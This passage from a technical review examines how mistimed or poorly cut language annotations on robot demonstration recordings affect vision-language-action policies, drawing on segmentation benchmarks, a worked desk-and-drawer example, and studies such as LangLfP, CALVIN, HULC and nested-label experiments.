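WGO-Bench gives some evidence that the improvement extends beyond the group's own annotations. It has 75 robot recordings and 25 first-person recordings of people. On the robot recordings, RoboAtom-Anno-9B reached a temporal F1 of 48.3, against 31.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the recordings of people, the 9B version scored 21.1 and the 27B version 28.3, against 14.1 for the best general model. The recordings of people are the harder test of transfer because RoboAtom's annotations cover only robots. All the scores on these recordings are low, and Wei and colleagues note that human actions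 are often brief and fragmented, with some lasting under a second.

How much of this mistiming would a person object to? In a separate test, reviewers judged model labels for 100 whole recordings.

| Model | mIoU | Temporal F1 at 0.7 | Recordings judged fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 44.9 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 37.8 | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on both measures of overlap, but the reviewers accepted more of GPT-5.6 Sol's recordings. The difference was only seven recordings out of 100, so the reversal may be due to chance. It is more telling that the reviewers accepted 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recordings in full, even though its F1 for single segments was only 37.8. This gap is partly because long recordings have more weight in F1, but the threshold probably also rejects boundaries that people find acceptable. A temporal F1 of 28 therefore does not mean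 that 72% of the labels would mislead an agent.

### Why models misplace boundaries

Wei and colleagues suggest several causes, but they did not test any of them separately.

The models saw two frames per second, so an action shorter than two seconds appeared in only about four frames. This limits the scores, because a predicted window that is one frame late at both ends can reach an IoU of 0.7 only if the action lasts at least 2.8 seconds. Hugging Face's labelling tool also samples a frame every half second by default. It prints the time on each frame so that the model can cite it, but the model still cannot see what happened between frames. RoboAtom-Anno had the same frame rate and scored much higher than the general models, so the frame rate does not explain the difference between them.

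Actions under two seconds make up 21.8% of the segments in long recordings and 11.7% in short ones. They probably contribute to the merging, but they cannot account for all of it. A model that missed all of these actions and no others would still predict 78% of the true number of segments, while the general models predicted 51% to 65%.

**Captions without times.** Many video models learn from descriptions of whole videos that state what happens but not when, which could explain their timing errors. The improvement from training on timed annotations fits this explanation, but that training also taught the model a particular set of skills and rules for dividing them. When Wei and colleagues trained the 9B model on existing public annotations, its skill F1 was 6.6. It rose to 17.1 after they mapped the labels to one vocabulary and removed ambiguous examples, so label consistency also matters.

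The model receives images as visual tokens, and compressing a long recording to fit a limited number of them may remove fine detail about timing. This would help explain why RoboAtom-Anno also does poorly on long recordings.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*. They separated finding possible boundaries from judging them, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 18,000 short videos from Kinetics-GEBD. In one condition, the model had to find the boundaries itself. In another, it revised a list of candidates from an algorithm, which picked times when the frames before were similar to each other, the frames after were similar to each other, and the two groups differed. A prediction counted as correct if its distance from a human-labeled boundary was within 5% of the video's length, which is half a second in a ten-second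 video.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, then Gemini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that were correct, and recall is the share of human-marked boundaries that the method found. Most of the boundaries Gemini reported on its own were correct, but it missed 45% of those people had marked. The candidates helped mainly by raising recall. These videos are short, so long recordings cannot be the only reason models miss boundaries.

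Kang and colleagues also compared Gemini's judgements with those of ten people on 100 candidate boundaries from long first-person videos. Gemini had accepted half of the candidates and rejected the other half. Its rate of agreement with the majority was within the range of the individual people's rates, and it mostly disagreed with the majority on candidates that also divided the people. They then used the same method to label 266 hours of video, producing 5,282 boundaries for a new benchmark, EgoBoundary. The human comparison supports Gemini's decisions about the candidates it saw, but it does not measure how many boundaries the algorithm failed to propose. The benchmark's reference omits those boundaries, so a model that finds one will lose points.

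## Descriptions attached to the wrong stretch of time

When a label is a second late, the cloning loss pairs some of the recorded actions with the wrong words. The effect on the policy depends on the states in which this happens.

Take all the windows in a dataset that have the description $l$, and one state $o$, such as a block held just above the desk. Let $N(a, o, l)$ be the number of times those windows show action $a$ in that state. The state's contribution to the loss is

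$$-\sum_a N(a, o, l)\, \log \pi(a \mid o, l).$$

Because the probabilities must sum to 1, this is smallest when each one equals the action's share of the examples. Now group the examples by the subtask $k$ that the robot was really performing. If $n_k(o,l)$ of them come from subtask $k$, and $p_k(a \mid o)$ is the distribution of actions among those, the best-fitting policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o, l) = \sum_k w_k(o,l)\, p_k(a \mid o), \qquad w_k(o,l) = \frac{n_k(o,l)}{\sum_j n_j(o,l)}.$$

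This is a mixture of the actions recorded under the description in that state, weighted by how often each subtask occurs there. The formula assumes a network that can fit every state separately, but a real network pools similar states, since a camera almost never records the same image twice. If training minimises squared error instead, the policy learns the mixture's mean, which can be a movement found in no recording, such as one halfway between lifting and lowering.

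### One second late

Suppose "pick up the block" covers seconds 5 to 8 of the desk recording instead of seconds 4 to 7. Of the window's 90 actions, 60 still belong to picking up the block, as the gripper finishes its reach, closes and lifts. The other 30 come once the block is in the air and show the arm carrying it to the drawer. Because the right and wrong examples occur in different states, their proportions don't predict how often the policy will be right. The best-fitting policy picks up the block and then starts to put it away, although the user asked only for the first step.

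The start of the reach is also missing from the windows labelled "pick up the block", so none of them shows what to do at second 4, when the gripper is still beside the drawer handle. The network has to generalise from later in the reach, which may work because the movement continues in much the same direction.

If every label in the recording is one second late, the neighbouring instructions change too. "Open the drawer" now includes the first second of the reach for the block, and "put the block in the drawer" ends with a second of pushing the drawer shut. Each instruction now ends with the start of the next recorded step. A user might never notice this when asking for the four steps in the original order, but would see the arm head for the drawer when they want the block on a shelf.

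Even a correctly timed label can cause this mistake if the policy predicts several actions at once, as many VLAs do. If each chunk has 30 actions and lasts one second, 29 of the 90 chunks that start inside the correct window run past second 7. About 16% of the actions across all 90 chunks would then belong to placing the block. *PerturBot* avoids this by requiring each chunk to stay inside the segment that its instruction describes.

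### Constant and random offsets

A constant offset moves every label by the same amount, as a clock fault would. A random offset varies from one window to the next. Random offsets don't cancel out, even if they are early as often as they are late. The next table shows why by counting how many of 90 copies of the desk recording have the label "pick up the block" in each second. In the last column, 30 windows are one second early, 30 are on time and 30 are one second late.

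| Time | What the arm does | Correct labels | All one second late | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 s | Pulls the drawer | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 4–5 s | Starts to reach for the block | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| 5–6 s | Finishes the reach | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6–7 s | Grips and lifts the block | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 7–8 s | Carries the block to the drawer | 0 | 90 | 30 |

Between seconds 4 and 7, the random offsets remove some examples, but all the remaining ones are correct. After second 7, all the examples come from the late windows. A window that ends at second 6 contains no actions from after second 7, so it can't counterbalance one that ends at second 8.

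The same holds for any distribution of end errors $\Delta_e$. Among $N$ recordings, the number that show the next action under the old label $x$ seconds after the named action has ended is $N \cdot P(\Delta_e > x)$. No window shows anything else there, so

$$w_{\text{next}} = \frac{N \cdot P(\Delta_e > x)}{N \cdot P(\Delta_e > x) + 0} = 1$$

whenever at least some windows run that late. Cutting the share of late windows from a third to a hundredth doesn't change this weight. It does leave fewer examples, and a real network may then rely more on what it has learned in other states, so rare late windows probably do less harm than the formula suggests.

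The ratio would change only with examples of some other behaviour under the same words and in the same state, such as recordings in which the operator lifts the block and then holds it still. A learned stopping signal needs similar examples. Variety in what happens next is not enough. If operators put the block in the drawer half the time and on a shelf the other half, the policy learns an even mixture of the two and assigns no probability to waiting.

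Early windows cause a similar problem before the action, because 30 of them pair the description with pulling the drawer. Correct examples may dilute this error more easily, since a large dataset could well contain recordings in which the robot leaves a half-open drawer and reaches for a block.

Random offsets also make it harder for the network to learn the difference between instructions. Between seconds 7 and 8, 30 recordings have the label "pick up the block" and 60 have "put the block in the drawer", but all 90 show the same carrying movement. These examples don't train the network to distinguish between the two instructions.

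### When the scene already gives the answer

Small shifts may not matter, mainly because the robot can see the scene. If every recording with an open drawer and a block on the desk continues with picking up the block, the image alone predicts the action. The distributions $p_k(a \mid o)$ are then the same for every label, so moving the labels does not change the best-fitting policy.

Current policies often rely on the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed the noun in instructions from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, but still scored each attempt against the original task. For two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the change had a limited effect on three of the four task suites and a larger effect on LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene. Random sentences lowered success on all four suites, so the policies did not ignore language altogether.

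Dependence on language also varies between policies. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions changed the success rate of ACT, an imitation-learning policy, by less than 1%, apparently because ACT ignores language. A two-armed version of π0.5 lost 64% of its success with paraphrases and 91% with random words. Mistimed labels could hardly harm ACT, but only because it would not follow a new instruction.

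A test of path error alone would probably miss damage from mistimed labels, because a model's average error can stay the same even when instructions affect which manoeuvre it chooses. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, trained driving models on recordings paired with spoken directions from a navigation app. One of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, predicted the car's path over the next three seconds with an average error of 0.69 metres, with or without the passenger's instruction. But 15 metres before an intersection, when the instruction named a legal manoeuvre that the driver had not taken, the model chose that manoeuvre 55% of the time, 31 percentage points more often than without an instruction.

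Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*. They gave 30% of simulated demonstrations the instruction for a different task, then trained small VLAs with and without a filter that removed suspicious examples. The reported success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Test | No filter | With filter |
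|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object scenes, different object requested | 15.0% | 30.9% |

The harm from the wrong labels did not show up on the ordinary LIBERO-Object test, where the unfiltered policy scored slightly higher than the filtered one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scenes, the unfiltered policy's success rate fell to 15.0%. It grasped the object usually requested in the scene in 40.3% of attempts and the one actually requested in 28.3%. The filter only partly solved the problem, since the filtered policy still succeeded in less than a third of attempts.

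Holk and colleagues changed the label of each entire demonstration, so their results are closer to measuring the effect of an offset as long as the action itself, and do not measure the effect of a one-second shift. In one of their examples, a recording of a robot picking up a bottle is labeled "Place bottle in box", the same mismatch that a label one subtask early would produce.

Their tests on a physical robot are a useful comparison because one version corrected the labels without discarding any recordings. Across 80 trials of looking at, approaching, picking up and placing objects, success rose from 73.8% with the wrong labels to 90.0% with the corrected ones. The 95% confidence intervals just overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

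The visible scene is least helpful for choosing the next action when one action ends and several others could follow. *Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for open-world video games, makes the related point that, when the activity changes, the instruction has to overcome the agent's tendency to continue familiar local behaviour. A small timing offset leaves the middle of each action correctly labelled but puts the wrong words beside these transitions. Even if the error rate is modest, the errors can therefore fall on the examples where language matters most.

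Policies also struggle when a user changes the instruction partway through a task. *Causeway* (2026) studies this situation and describes earlier work that attributed poor switching to too little contrast between tasks in the training data. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) added that contrast by recording different behaviours from identical starting scenes and giving each behaviour its own instruction. With this data, the success rate of their world action model, which predicts future video together with actions, rose from 11% to 48% in new scenes. The scene no longer determines the action in such data, so it should matter more that labels are timed accurately.

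### Shifted clips and mistimed narration

The most direct measurements of the effect of shifted windows come from action recognition, in which a model names the action in a video clip. In 2017, Moltisanti and colleagues trained recognisers on clips with their original start and end times. They then tested the recognisers on clips whose boundaries they had moved by up to two seconds in either direction, in half-second steps. They kept only clips whose temporal IoU with the original was at least 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of their neural network.

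| Dataset | Typical clip length | Original boundaries | Moved boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEOID | 1–2.5 s | 93.5% | 83.8% |
| CMU | 5–15 s | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| GTEA Gaze+ | 1–2.5 s | 61.2% | 59.6% |

Moving the boundaries of the test clips lowered accuracy most on BEOID, which had the most consistent boundaries, and least on GTEA Gaze+, which had the least consistent. Moltisanti and colleagues warn against reading the small drop on GTEA Gaze+ as robustness. If the original boundaries are already inconsistent, moving them doesn't make the test clips systematically less like the training clips.

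These tests changed the clips after training, and many of the new clips were longer or shorter as well as shifted. In a second experiment, which is closer to training on random errors, Moltisanti and colleagues doubled the training set by adding clips with moved boundaries. On BEOID, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.6% on the moved test clips but fell from 93.5% to 92.3% on the originals. On GTEA Gaze+, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.1% on the moved clips and from 61.2% to 57.9% on the originals.

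Consistent boundaries helped more. When three people relabelled GTEA Gaze+ using the explicit rule about action phases, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.6%. The test clips also got the new boundaries, so part of the gain may come from an easier test. A recogniser gives one answer for a whole clip, so a correct middle can make up for a wrong end. A cloned policy chooses an action at every step, so it may be more sensitive to boundary errors.

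Narrated video has much larger offsets. HowTo100M is a collection of about 1.2 million instructional YouTube videos, with narration transcribed by automatic speech recognition. Each sentence's timestamp records when the presenter spoke, but the action may come earlier or later. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, checked ten hours of these videos by hand. Only 30% of the sentences described something visible, and only 15% were well aligned with it, so about half of the usable sentences had the wrong time. Presenters also described steps out of order, so no single correction to the timestamps would fix the labels.

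Han and colleagues first trained a network on the times when the sentences were spoken. They then moved a sentence to a new time if two networks placed it at roughly the same time, which changed about 30% of the timestamps. They also stopped training on the half of the sentences that seemed least related to the video. The share of sentences that the network matched to the right moment rose from 45.8% to 49.4%. In a separate test of matching descriptions to cooking clips, the correct clip ranked first 20.1% of the time, up from 16.8%.

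The improvement can't all be due to better timing, because the second stage also removed irrelevant sentences and added training steps. When Han and colleagues removed too many sentences, keeping only a quarter, the share matched correctly fell to 42.5%, lower than with the original speech times. Other methods keep the uncertain times and use a loss that tolerates misalignment.

More recent systems still have timing errors. *Temporally-Grounded Language Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a model announces the removal of a lens cover after the person has started removing it. The announcement scored 0.846 for meaning and 0.016 for timing, both out of 1. In *SuperSuit* (2026), robot operators name subtasks aloud while demonstrating them. In 100 recordings of crate stacking, 82% of the proposed boundaries were within one second of the time a person settled on after review, and the rest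 were further off, even though the operators were describing their own actions.

### Timing experiments on policies

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy twice on the same recordings, changing only the times of the descriptions. Several robot and game studies have varied other kinds of timing, with mixed results.

In *When to Switch* (2026), a VLA uses a prediction of when one phase of movement will end and the next will begin. Shifting this prediction by even a single step while the robot was acting lowered success on a simulated benchmark. One version's success rate fell from 32.8% with no shift to 24.6% at the worst shift tested. Adding random variation to the transition times reduced the larger drops. These results show that a policy can depend on precise transition times, but the shifts did not change the policy's training labels.

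*Chronos Policy* (2026) is closer to training with random offsets, although it varied the timing of sensor readings and movements instead of descriptions. Randomising these times during training, without giving the policy their values, reduced success under normal timing from 73.1% to 53.6% on a conveyor task and from 61.6% to 29.8% on another task. On the conveyor task, this randomisation also improved performance under several unusual timings. Moltisanti and colleagues found a similar trade-off on BEOID.

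*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its method detects when a robot's movement changes phase, and the policies performed well even after the researchers added considerable noise to the detected times. But these times only adjusted the strength of some training updates, so a wrong time never changed which action the policy had to copy. By contrast, a misplaced description can assign an action to the wrong instruction.

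*D2E* (2025) used recordings of computer games to train a model to infer keypresses from video, with a fixed delay between the two. Accuracy collapsed with no delay, and delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds worked about equally well. The model needed video from after a keypress to identify it, so the result concerns how much of that later video the model receives and doesn't show that constant label offsets are harmless.

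Shifting descriptions would also mean deciding when an instruction should begin. In the driving recordings, the passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the car completed the manoeuvre. A label that started only when the car began to turn would leave out the time when the driver has heard the instruction but must wait. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent for virtual worlds, uses some recordings that players described afterwards and others in which one player instructed another. It calls the second kind "more causally correct" because the words always come before the action.

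Martinez-Sanchez and Greer note that a description written afterwards was not issued at any point during the drive, so someone has to assign it a time. They have collected such descriptions from four people and plan to train identical models on the same drives with either these or the original spoken instructions, but have not yet reported results. That comparison changes the wording as well as the timing. They also propose placing the same words at several times, but only to count how many usable examples each choice leaves, not to train a model on each version.

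## Windows that are shorter or longer than the action

A window can also be too short or too long for the action, and then no shift will make its description fit. This is common because many training pipelines cut recordings at a preset length, or at random lengths within a preset range, without checking where actions start and stop. This needs no boundary annotation and works on any amount of recording, but whoever writes the description has to describe whatever the window contains.

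For a recording of length $T$ with subtasks of lengths $L_1, \dots, L_n$, the share of all windows of length $W$ that lie inside a single subtask is

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\, L_i - W)}{T - W}.$$

The desk recording lasts $T = 12$ seconds and has subtasks of 4, 3, 3 and 2 seconds. For each of four window lengths, the table gives this share and the share of windows that contain at least one whole subtask.

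| Window length | Inside one subtask | Contains a whole subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 73% | 0% |
| 2 s | 40% | 0% |
| 4 s | 0% | 25% |
| 6 s | 0% | 83% |

No window length reliably captures one whole subtask and nothing else. One-second windows usually show a single subtask but never all of it. Six-second windows usually contain a whole subtask, along with parts of the subtasks before and after it.

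### Movements, guesses and summaries

Between seconds 4 and 5 of the desk recording, the gripper leaves the drawer handle and moves towards the block. An annotator who sees only that second could accurately write "move your hand to the right", or could guess what the operator is about to do and write "pick up the block".

Users seldom give the literal description as a request. If every annotator is this literal, the windows labelled "pick up the block" will lack the start of the reach, just as they would if every label were a second late.

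Guessing gives the start of the reach the more useful instruction, but the guess may be wrong, since the operator might have been about to push the block aside. A wrong guess probably does little harm at this point, because the arm moves in much the same way to grasp the block as to push it. The recorded actions therefore suit both instructions until the movements diverge.

Long windows have the opposite problem because they can span several subtasks. A window from second 2 to second 8 contains 60 actions of pulling the drawer, 90 of picking up the block and 30 of carrying it. An annotator asked for the main action would write "pick up the block", and half of the actions under that label would belong to other subtasks. "Finish opening the drawer, pick up the block and start carrying it" would be accurate, but nobody would give a robot that instruction.

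Summaries can also omit whole steps, particularly if they describe only the change from the first frame to the last. Over the full 12 seconds, the block disappears from the desk, and the drawer is closed at both the start and the end. "Put the block in the drawer" describes that change but omits opening and closing the drawer, so the policy gets 180 examples of moving the drawer without the words "open" or "close".

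### LangLfP

The main evidence that a policy can learn from windows cut without regard to action boundaries is LangLfP (language-conditioned learning from play), which Lynch and Sermanet introduced in 2020. They used about seven hours of play in a simulated room, where a robot arm could move a block, a drawer and a sliding door and press three buttons. They cut the recordings into about 10 million short, overlapping windows, and annotators labelled a random 10,000 of these (0.1%).

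Each annotator watched a looping clip, with its first and last frames shown beside it, and answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Several things could happen in one clip, so Lynch and Sermanet told annotators to describe only the main actions and to think of the instruction that would lead another person to produce a similar video.

The paper describes the windows as 1 to 2 seconds long, but its training settings specify 16 to 32 steps, which is 0.5 to 1.1 seconds at 30 actions a second. The annotators may therefore have watched longer clips than the policy trained on.

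Of the 31 labels that Lynch and Sermanet print as a random sample, 12 join two or more movements, such as "drop the object on the table and reach for the door handle". Six describe only a movement of the hand, a reach or a grasp, such as "slightly close your hand", and one is "do nothing". Even a window of a second or two can therefore contain more than one action or only part of one.

The other 99.9% of windows have no text, so the policy receives the last frame as a goal image instead. One network, $f_{\text{img}}$, turns goal images into short vectors, and another, $f_{\text{text}}$, turns instructions into vectors of the same kind. A single policy acts on either. With $g$ for a goal image and $l$ for an instruction, the loss is

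$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau, g)}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{img}}(g)\big)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau, l)}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{text}}(l)\big)\Big].$$

Because goal images are always correct labels, most of the data can teach the policy how to move the arm and the objects without the risk of a bad description. The text can then mainly select among behaviours the policy has already learned. But the unlabelled windows don't reduce the effect of errors in the text. If the two kinds of batch are the same size, each labelled window is sampled about 1,000 times as often as an unlabelled one.

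### Play against separate demonstrations

Lynch and Sermanet compared LangLfP with a policy trained on separate demonstrations of the 18 test tasks. There were 100 demonstrations of each task, about 1.5 hours in total, and annotators described them in the same way. Each demonstration averaged three seconds, about the length of a subtask in the desk recording. Lynch and Sermanet also trained a version of LangLfP on only 1.5 hours of play to match the amount of data. All the policies in the table used camera images.

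| Training data | Instruction at test time | Single tasks | Four-stage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours of separate demonstrations | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| 1.5 hours of play, 10,000 labelled windows | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| 7 hours of play, 10,000 labelled windows | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| 7 hours of play, no text labels | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |

On both tests, the policy trained on 1.5 hours of play did far better than the one trained on demonstrations. The reported confidence intervals, from three training runs of each policy, are far from overlapping. This suggests that a policy does not need cleanly segmented data, since the play windows lacked the clean boundaries of the demonstrations.

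The four-stage score is the average share of subtasks completed, not the share of attempts that complete all four. The policy receives one instruction at a time and has eight seconds to carry it out. It gets the next instruction half a second after it succeeds, and the attempt ends if it runs out of time. A score of 25.0% means that the policy completed an average of one subtask out of four, and 7.1% means about 0.3.

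The scores on the two tests are consistent with each other. If a policy has the same chance $p$ of completing each subtask it reaches, its expected four-stage score is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4}{4}.$$

With the single-task success rates as $p$, this gives 6.2% for the policy trained on demonstrations and 21.2% for the one trained on 1.5 hours of play. These are close to the actual scores of 7.1% and 25.0%. The gap on single tasks can therefore explain most of the four-stage gap, even if training on play gives no advantage in moving from one task to the next.

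### What else differed

The comparison changed several things besides the segmentation, most obviously the variety of behaviour, which was greater in play. When Lynch and Sermanet made the network larger, the policies trained on play kept improving, while those trained on demonstrations peaked and then got worse. They think the larger networks made use of the variety in play.

The two policies also differed in how well their training data covered the starting position of the tests. Lynch and Sermanet put the arm in the same neutral position before every test. Demonstrations tend to start in a position that suits the task, such as near the drawer when the task is to open it, whereas windows of play can start anywhere. When the policy trained on demonstrations started from the first state of a demonstration, it did well on the first task but still failed to move on to the others.

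The play-trained policy also had more language, with 10,000 labelled windows against the other policy's 1,800 labelled demonstrations. The labelled windows seem to have come from the full seven hours of play, because Lynch and Sermanet mention restricting only the unlabelled part. If so, the play-trained policy was trained on considerably more than 1.5 hours of behaviour, since 10,000 windows averaging 0.8 seconds each contain about 2.2 hours, less any overlap.

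The baseline also differed in that it used only text, without goal images. The same joint training would have been possible with demonstrations, because the last frame of any stretch could have served as a goal image.

The last two rows of the results table give better evidence about the descriptions themselves. Both policies trained on the same seven hours of play, but one followed text and the other followed goal images. Their scores were nearly equal, so instructions learned from random windows worked about as well as goal images, which are correct labels by construction.

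This result has limits too. About 74% of the test instructions already appeared in the play data, so many of the labels must have named the test tasks. Both policies also used random windows, so the comparison can't show whether windows cut at action boundaries would have helped. Testing this would require labelling the same play data with both kinds of window.

More labels might also make up for poor ones. Doubling the number of labelled windows from 5,000 to 10,000 made little difference to policies that received the exact positions of objects. Camera-based policies were still improving at 10,000, which Lynch and Sermanet attribute to the difficulty of connecting words to images.

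### Windows in CALVIN and HULC

Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022) used a program instead of annotators to decide what each window showed in *CALVIN*, a benchmark for robots that follow sequences of instructions in simulation. They recorded about 24 hours of play and defined 34 tasks by the change each makes to the scene. Opening the drawer, for example, means pulling it out by at least 10 centimetres.

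The program draws a random window of 64 frames, or about 2.1 seconds, and compares the simulator's state in the first and last frames. If a task has been completed, and no task was already complete halfway through, the program labels the window with one of about 11 instructions for that task. Mees and colleagues added the halfway rule so that windows would include the arm's approach, because a robot has to follow instructions from any starting position. A random one-second window, as in LangLfP, may not include the approach.

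These labels reliably identify the outcome, but the windows still don't match the actions. CALVIN defines lifting a block from the table as raising it at least five centimetres, starting from a frame in which the gripper isn't touching it. Suppose the block in the desk recording reaches that height at second 6.5. Qualifying windows then start between about seconds 4.4 and 5.4 and end between about seconds 6.5 and 7.5. Every qualifying window misses the start of the reach, and some include half a second of carrying the block to the drawer.

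The policy then trains on even shorter windows of 16 to 32 frames. Mees and colleagues don't explain how they shorten the 64-frame labelled windows. The method could matter a lot, because the halfway rule means the first 32 frames never contain a completed task. If training used randomly placed 32-frame pieces, and tasks were equally likely to finish at any point in the second half, about half of the pieces would end before the task was done. A piece labelled "open the drawer" might show only the arm moving towards the handle.

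Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used the same benchmark to develop a better policy, HULC. They trained it on windows of 20 to 32 frames and also used the last frame as the goal when a window had no text. They tested 17 variants of HULC, changing such things as the language model, the camera inputs and the training losses, but not the window length. The original CALVIN experiments didn't test window length either, so neither study measured the effect of raising the minimum from 16 frames to 20.

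HULC's results show that a policy can improve greatly without better windows. CALVIN's original baseline, a version of LangLfP's method, completed the first instruction of a sequence in 34.4% of attempts. A version that predicted relative arm movements instead of absolute positions and trained on randomly shifted images completed it in 76.4%, and HULC reached 82.7%. All three used the same labelled data. Most of the baseline's failures on the first instruction were therefore avoidable with the existing labels, although poorly cut windows could explain some of the remaining ones.

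One of HULC's losses might be especially sensitive to how the windows are cut. It trains the network to give a window of video and its instruction similar representations, and to separate that video from the other instructions in the batch. Mees, Hermann and Burgard note that an instruction's meaning becomes clear only after several steps of action. If a window ends while the arm is still approaching the desk, the video may look the same for opening the drawer as for picking up a block, but the loss still trains the network to separate each video from the other's instruction.

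### Longer descriptions and nested labels

A long window is less of a problem if its description names every step. Chen, Bahl and Pathak (*PlayFusion*, 2023) trained policies on play labelled with instructions such as "pick up the carrot and place it in the pan", then tested them on new combinations of the steps, such as picking up the carrot and putting it in the toaster. In three real-world settings, their policy succeeded in 45%, 30% and 20% of attempts, compared with 20%, 0% and 10% for the best of the three earlier methods. A policy can therefore learn to separate and recombine two steps that always appeared under one description, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues did not train a version with a separate label for each step, so it is unclear how much the joint descriptions contributed to the failures.

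Another approach is to label the same recording at several lengths. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) uses three nested levels. A composite label describes the whole task, an atomic label describes one subtask, and a primitive label describes a single movement such as a reach or a grasp. In the desk recording, the interval between seconds 4 and 5 would have the labels "put the block away in the drawer", "pick up the block" and "reach for the block". Annotators can therefore record both the movement and the intention, each with a window of its own length.

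For RoboCasa 365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, Kim and colleagues added the primitive level automatically. Their software finds boundaries from when the gripper opens or closes and how the arm moves. It produced 27,113 primitive segments from 4,100 recordings, an average of about 6.6 per recording. The second benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, came with primitive labels.

They separately tested varied wording by giving each segment four descriptions, ranging from a terse command to a detailed account of the arm's movement. All policies started from the same pretrained network and trained for the same number of steps. The next table gives the share of tasks completed on RoboCasa 365 and the average progress through each task on BEHAVIOR-1K, where complete successes were too rare to compare.

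Two kinds of instructor guided the policies. With the oracle instructor, people wrote the steps in advance, and the simulator's state determined when to move to the next one. With the other instructor, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote the steps after seeing the opening scene, and a smaller model used camera footage to decide when each step was complete.

| Labels | RoboCasa, oracle | RoboCasa, Fable 5 | BEHAVIOR, oracle | BEHAVIOR, Fable 5 |
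|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask only | 40.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Subtask with the overall task | 41.7% | 40.2% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Three nested levels | 45.6% | 44.0% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Varied wording | 42.5% | 40.6% | 16.0% | 10.3% |
| Nested levels and varied wording | 51.7% | 48.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |

A policy with only one fixed description of the whole task scored much lower, at 16.9% on RoboCasa 365 and 7.6% on BEHAVIOR-1K. This suggests that a single label is too coarse for a long recording. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter windows in training, because the instructor also told the policies in the table when to begin each step during the test.

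The evidence for nested levels on their own is mixed. On RoboCasa 365 with the oracle, they raised success by 3.9 percentage points over subtask labels that included the overall task, or about 19 of the 480 test attempts across two training runs. On BEHAVIOR-1K, they did not improve on subtask labels alone. Combining nested levels with varied wording gave the best result in all four columns, so the two kinds of label may complement each other. It is too early to say how general this is, because there were only two runs and the test tasks also appeared in training.

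The nested labels had their clearest effect on short commands. Kim and colleagues tested two of the RoboCasa policies on six such commands and checked whether the arm moved far enough in the requested direction. The policy trained only on subtask labels followed "move the arm down" in 11% of attempts, while the policy trained with nested labels followed it in 78%. For "move the arm back", the rates were 3% and 44%. These figures come from one training run per policy and measure only movement, not successful manipulation.

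Short commands are useful when a robot gets stuck. In one of Lynch and Sermanet's demonstrations, the arm caught on the sliding door on its way to the red button. The operator told it to move back, open the door further, and then press the button. A dataset with labels only for complete subtasks would contain no examples of the instruction to move back.

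## Boundaries that cut actions in half and when agents learn to stop

The end of a window is also evidence of when an instruction is complete, but behaviour cloning does not use it. The loss sums terms from $s$ to $e$ and has no term for finishing. A policy can therefore learn to open a drawer but have no output that indicates the drawer is open. A separate stopping condition has to determine when the agent moves on to the next instruction. If that condition is learned from the ends of the windows, a misplaced boundary can teach the agent to stop halfway through an action or to continue past its end.

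### The options framework

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the standard description of skills that start and stop in 1999. They called such a skill an option and gave it three parts:

$$o = (I, \pi, \beta).$$

In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the initiation set $I$ contains the states in which a skill may start, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ chooses the skill's actions, and the termination function $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the skill ends in state $s$. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the skill takes an action, arrives in a new state $s$, and ends there with probability $\beta(s)$. Otherwise it keeps control and acts again. When the skill ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls this arrangement call-and-return execution.

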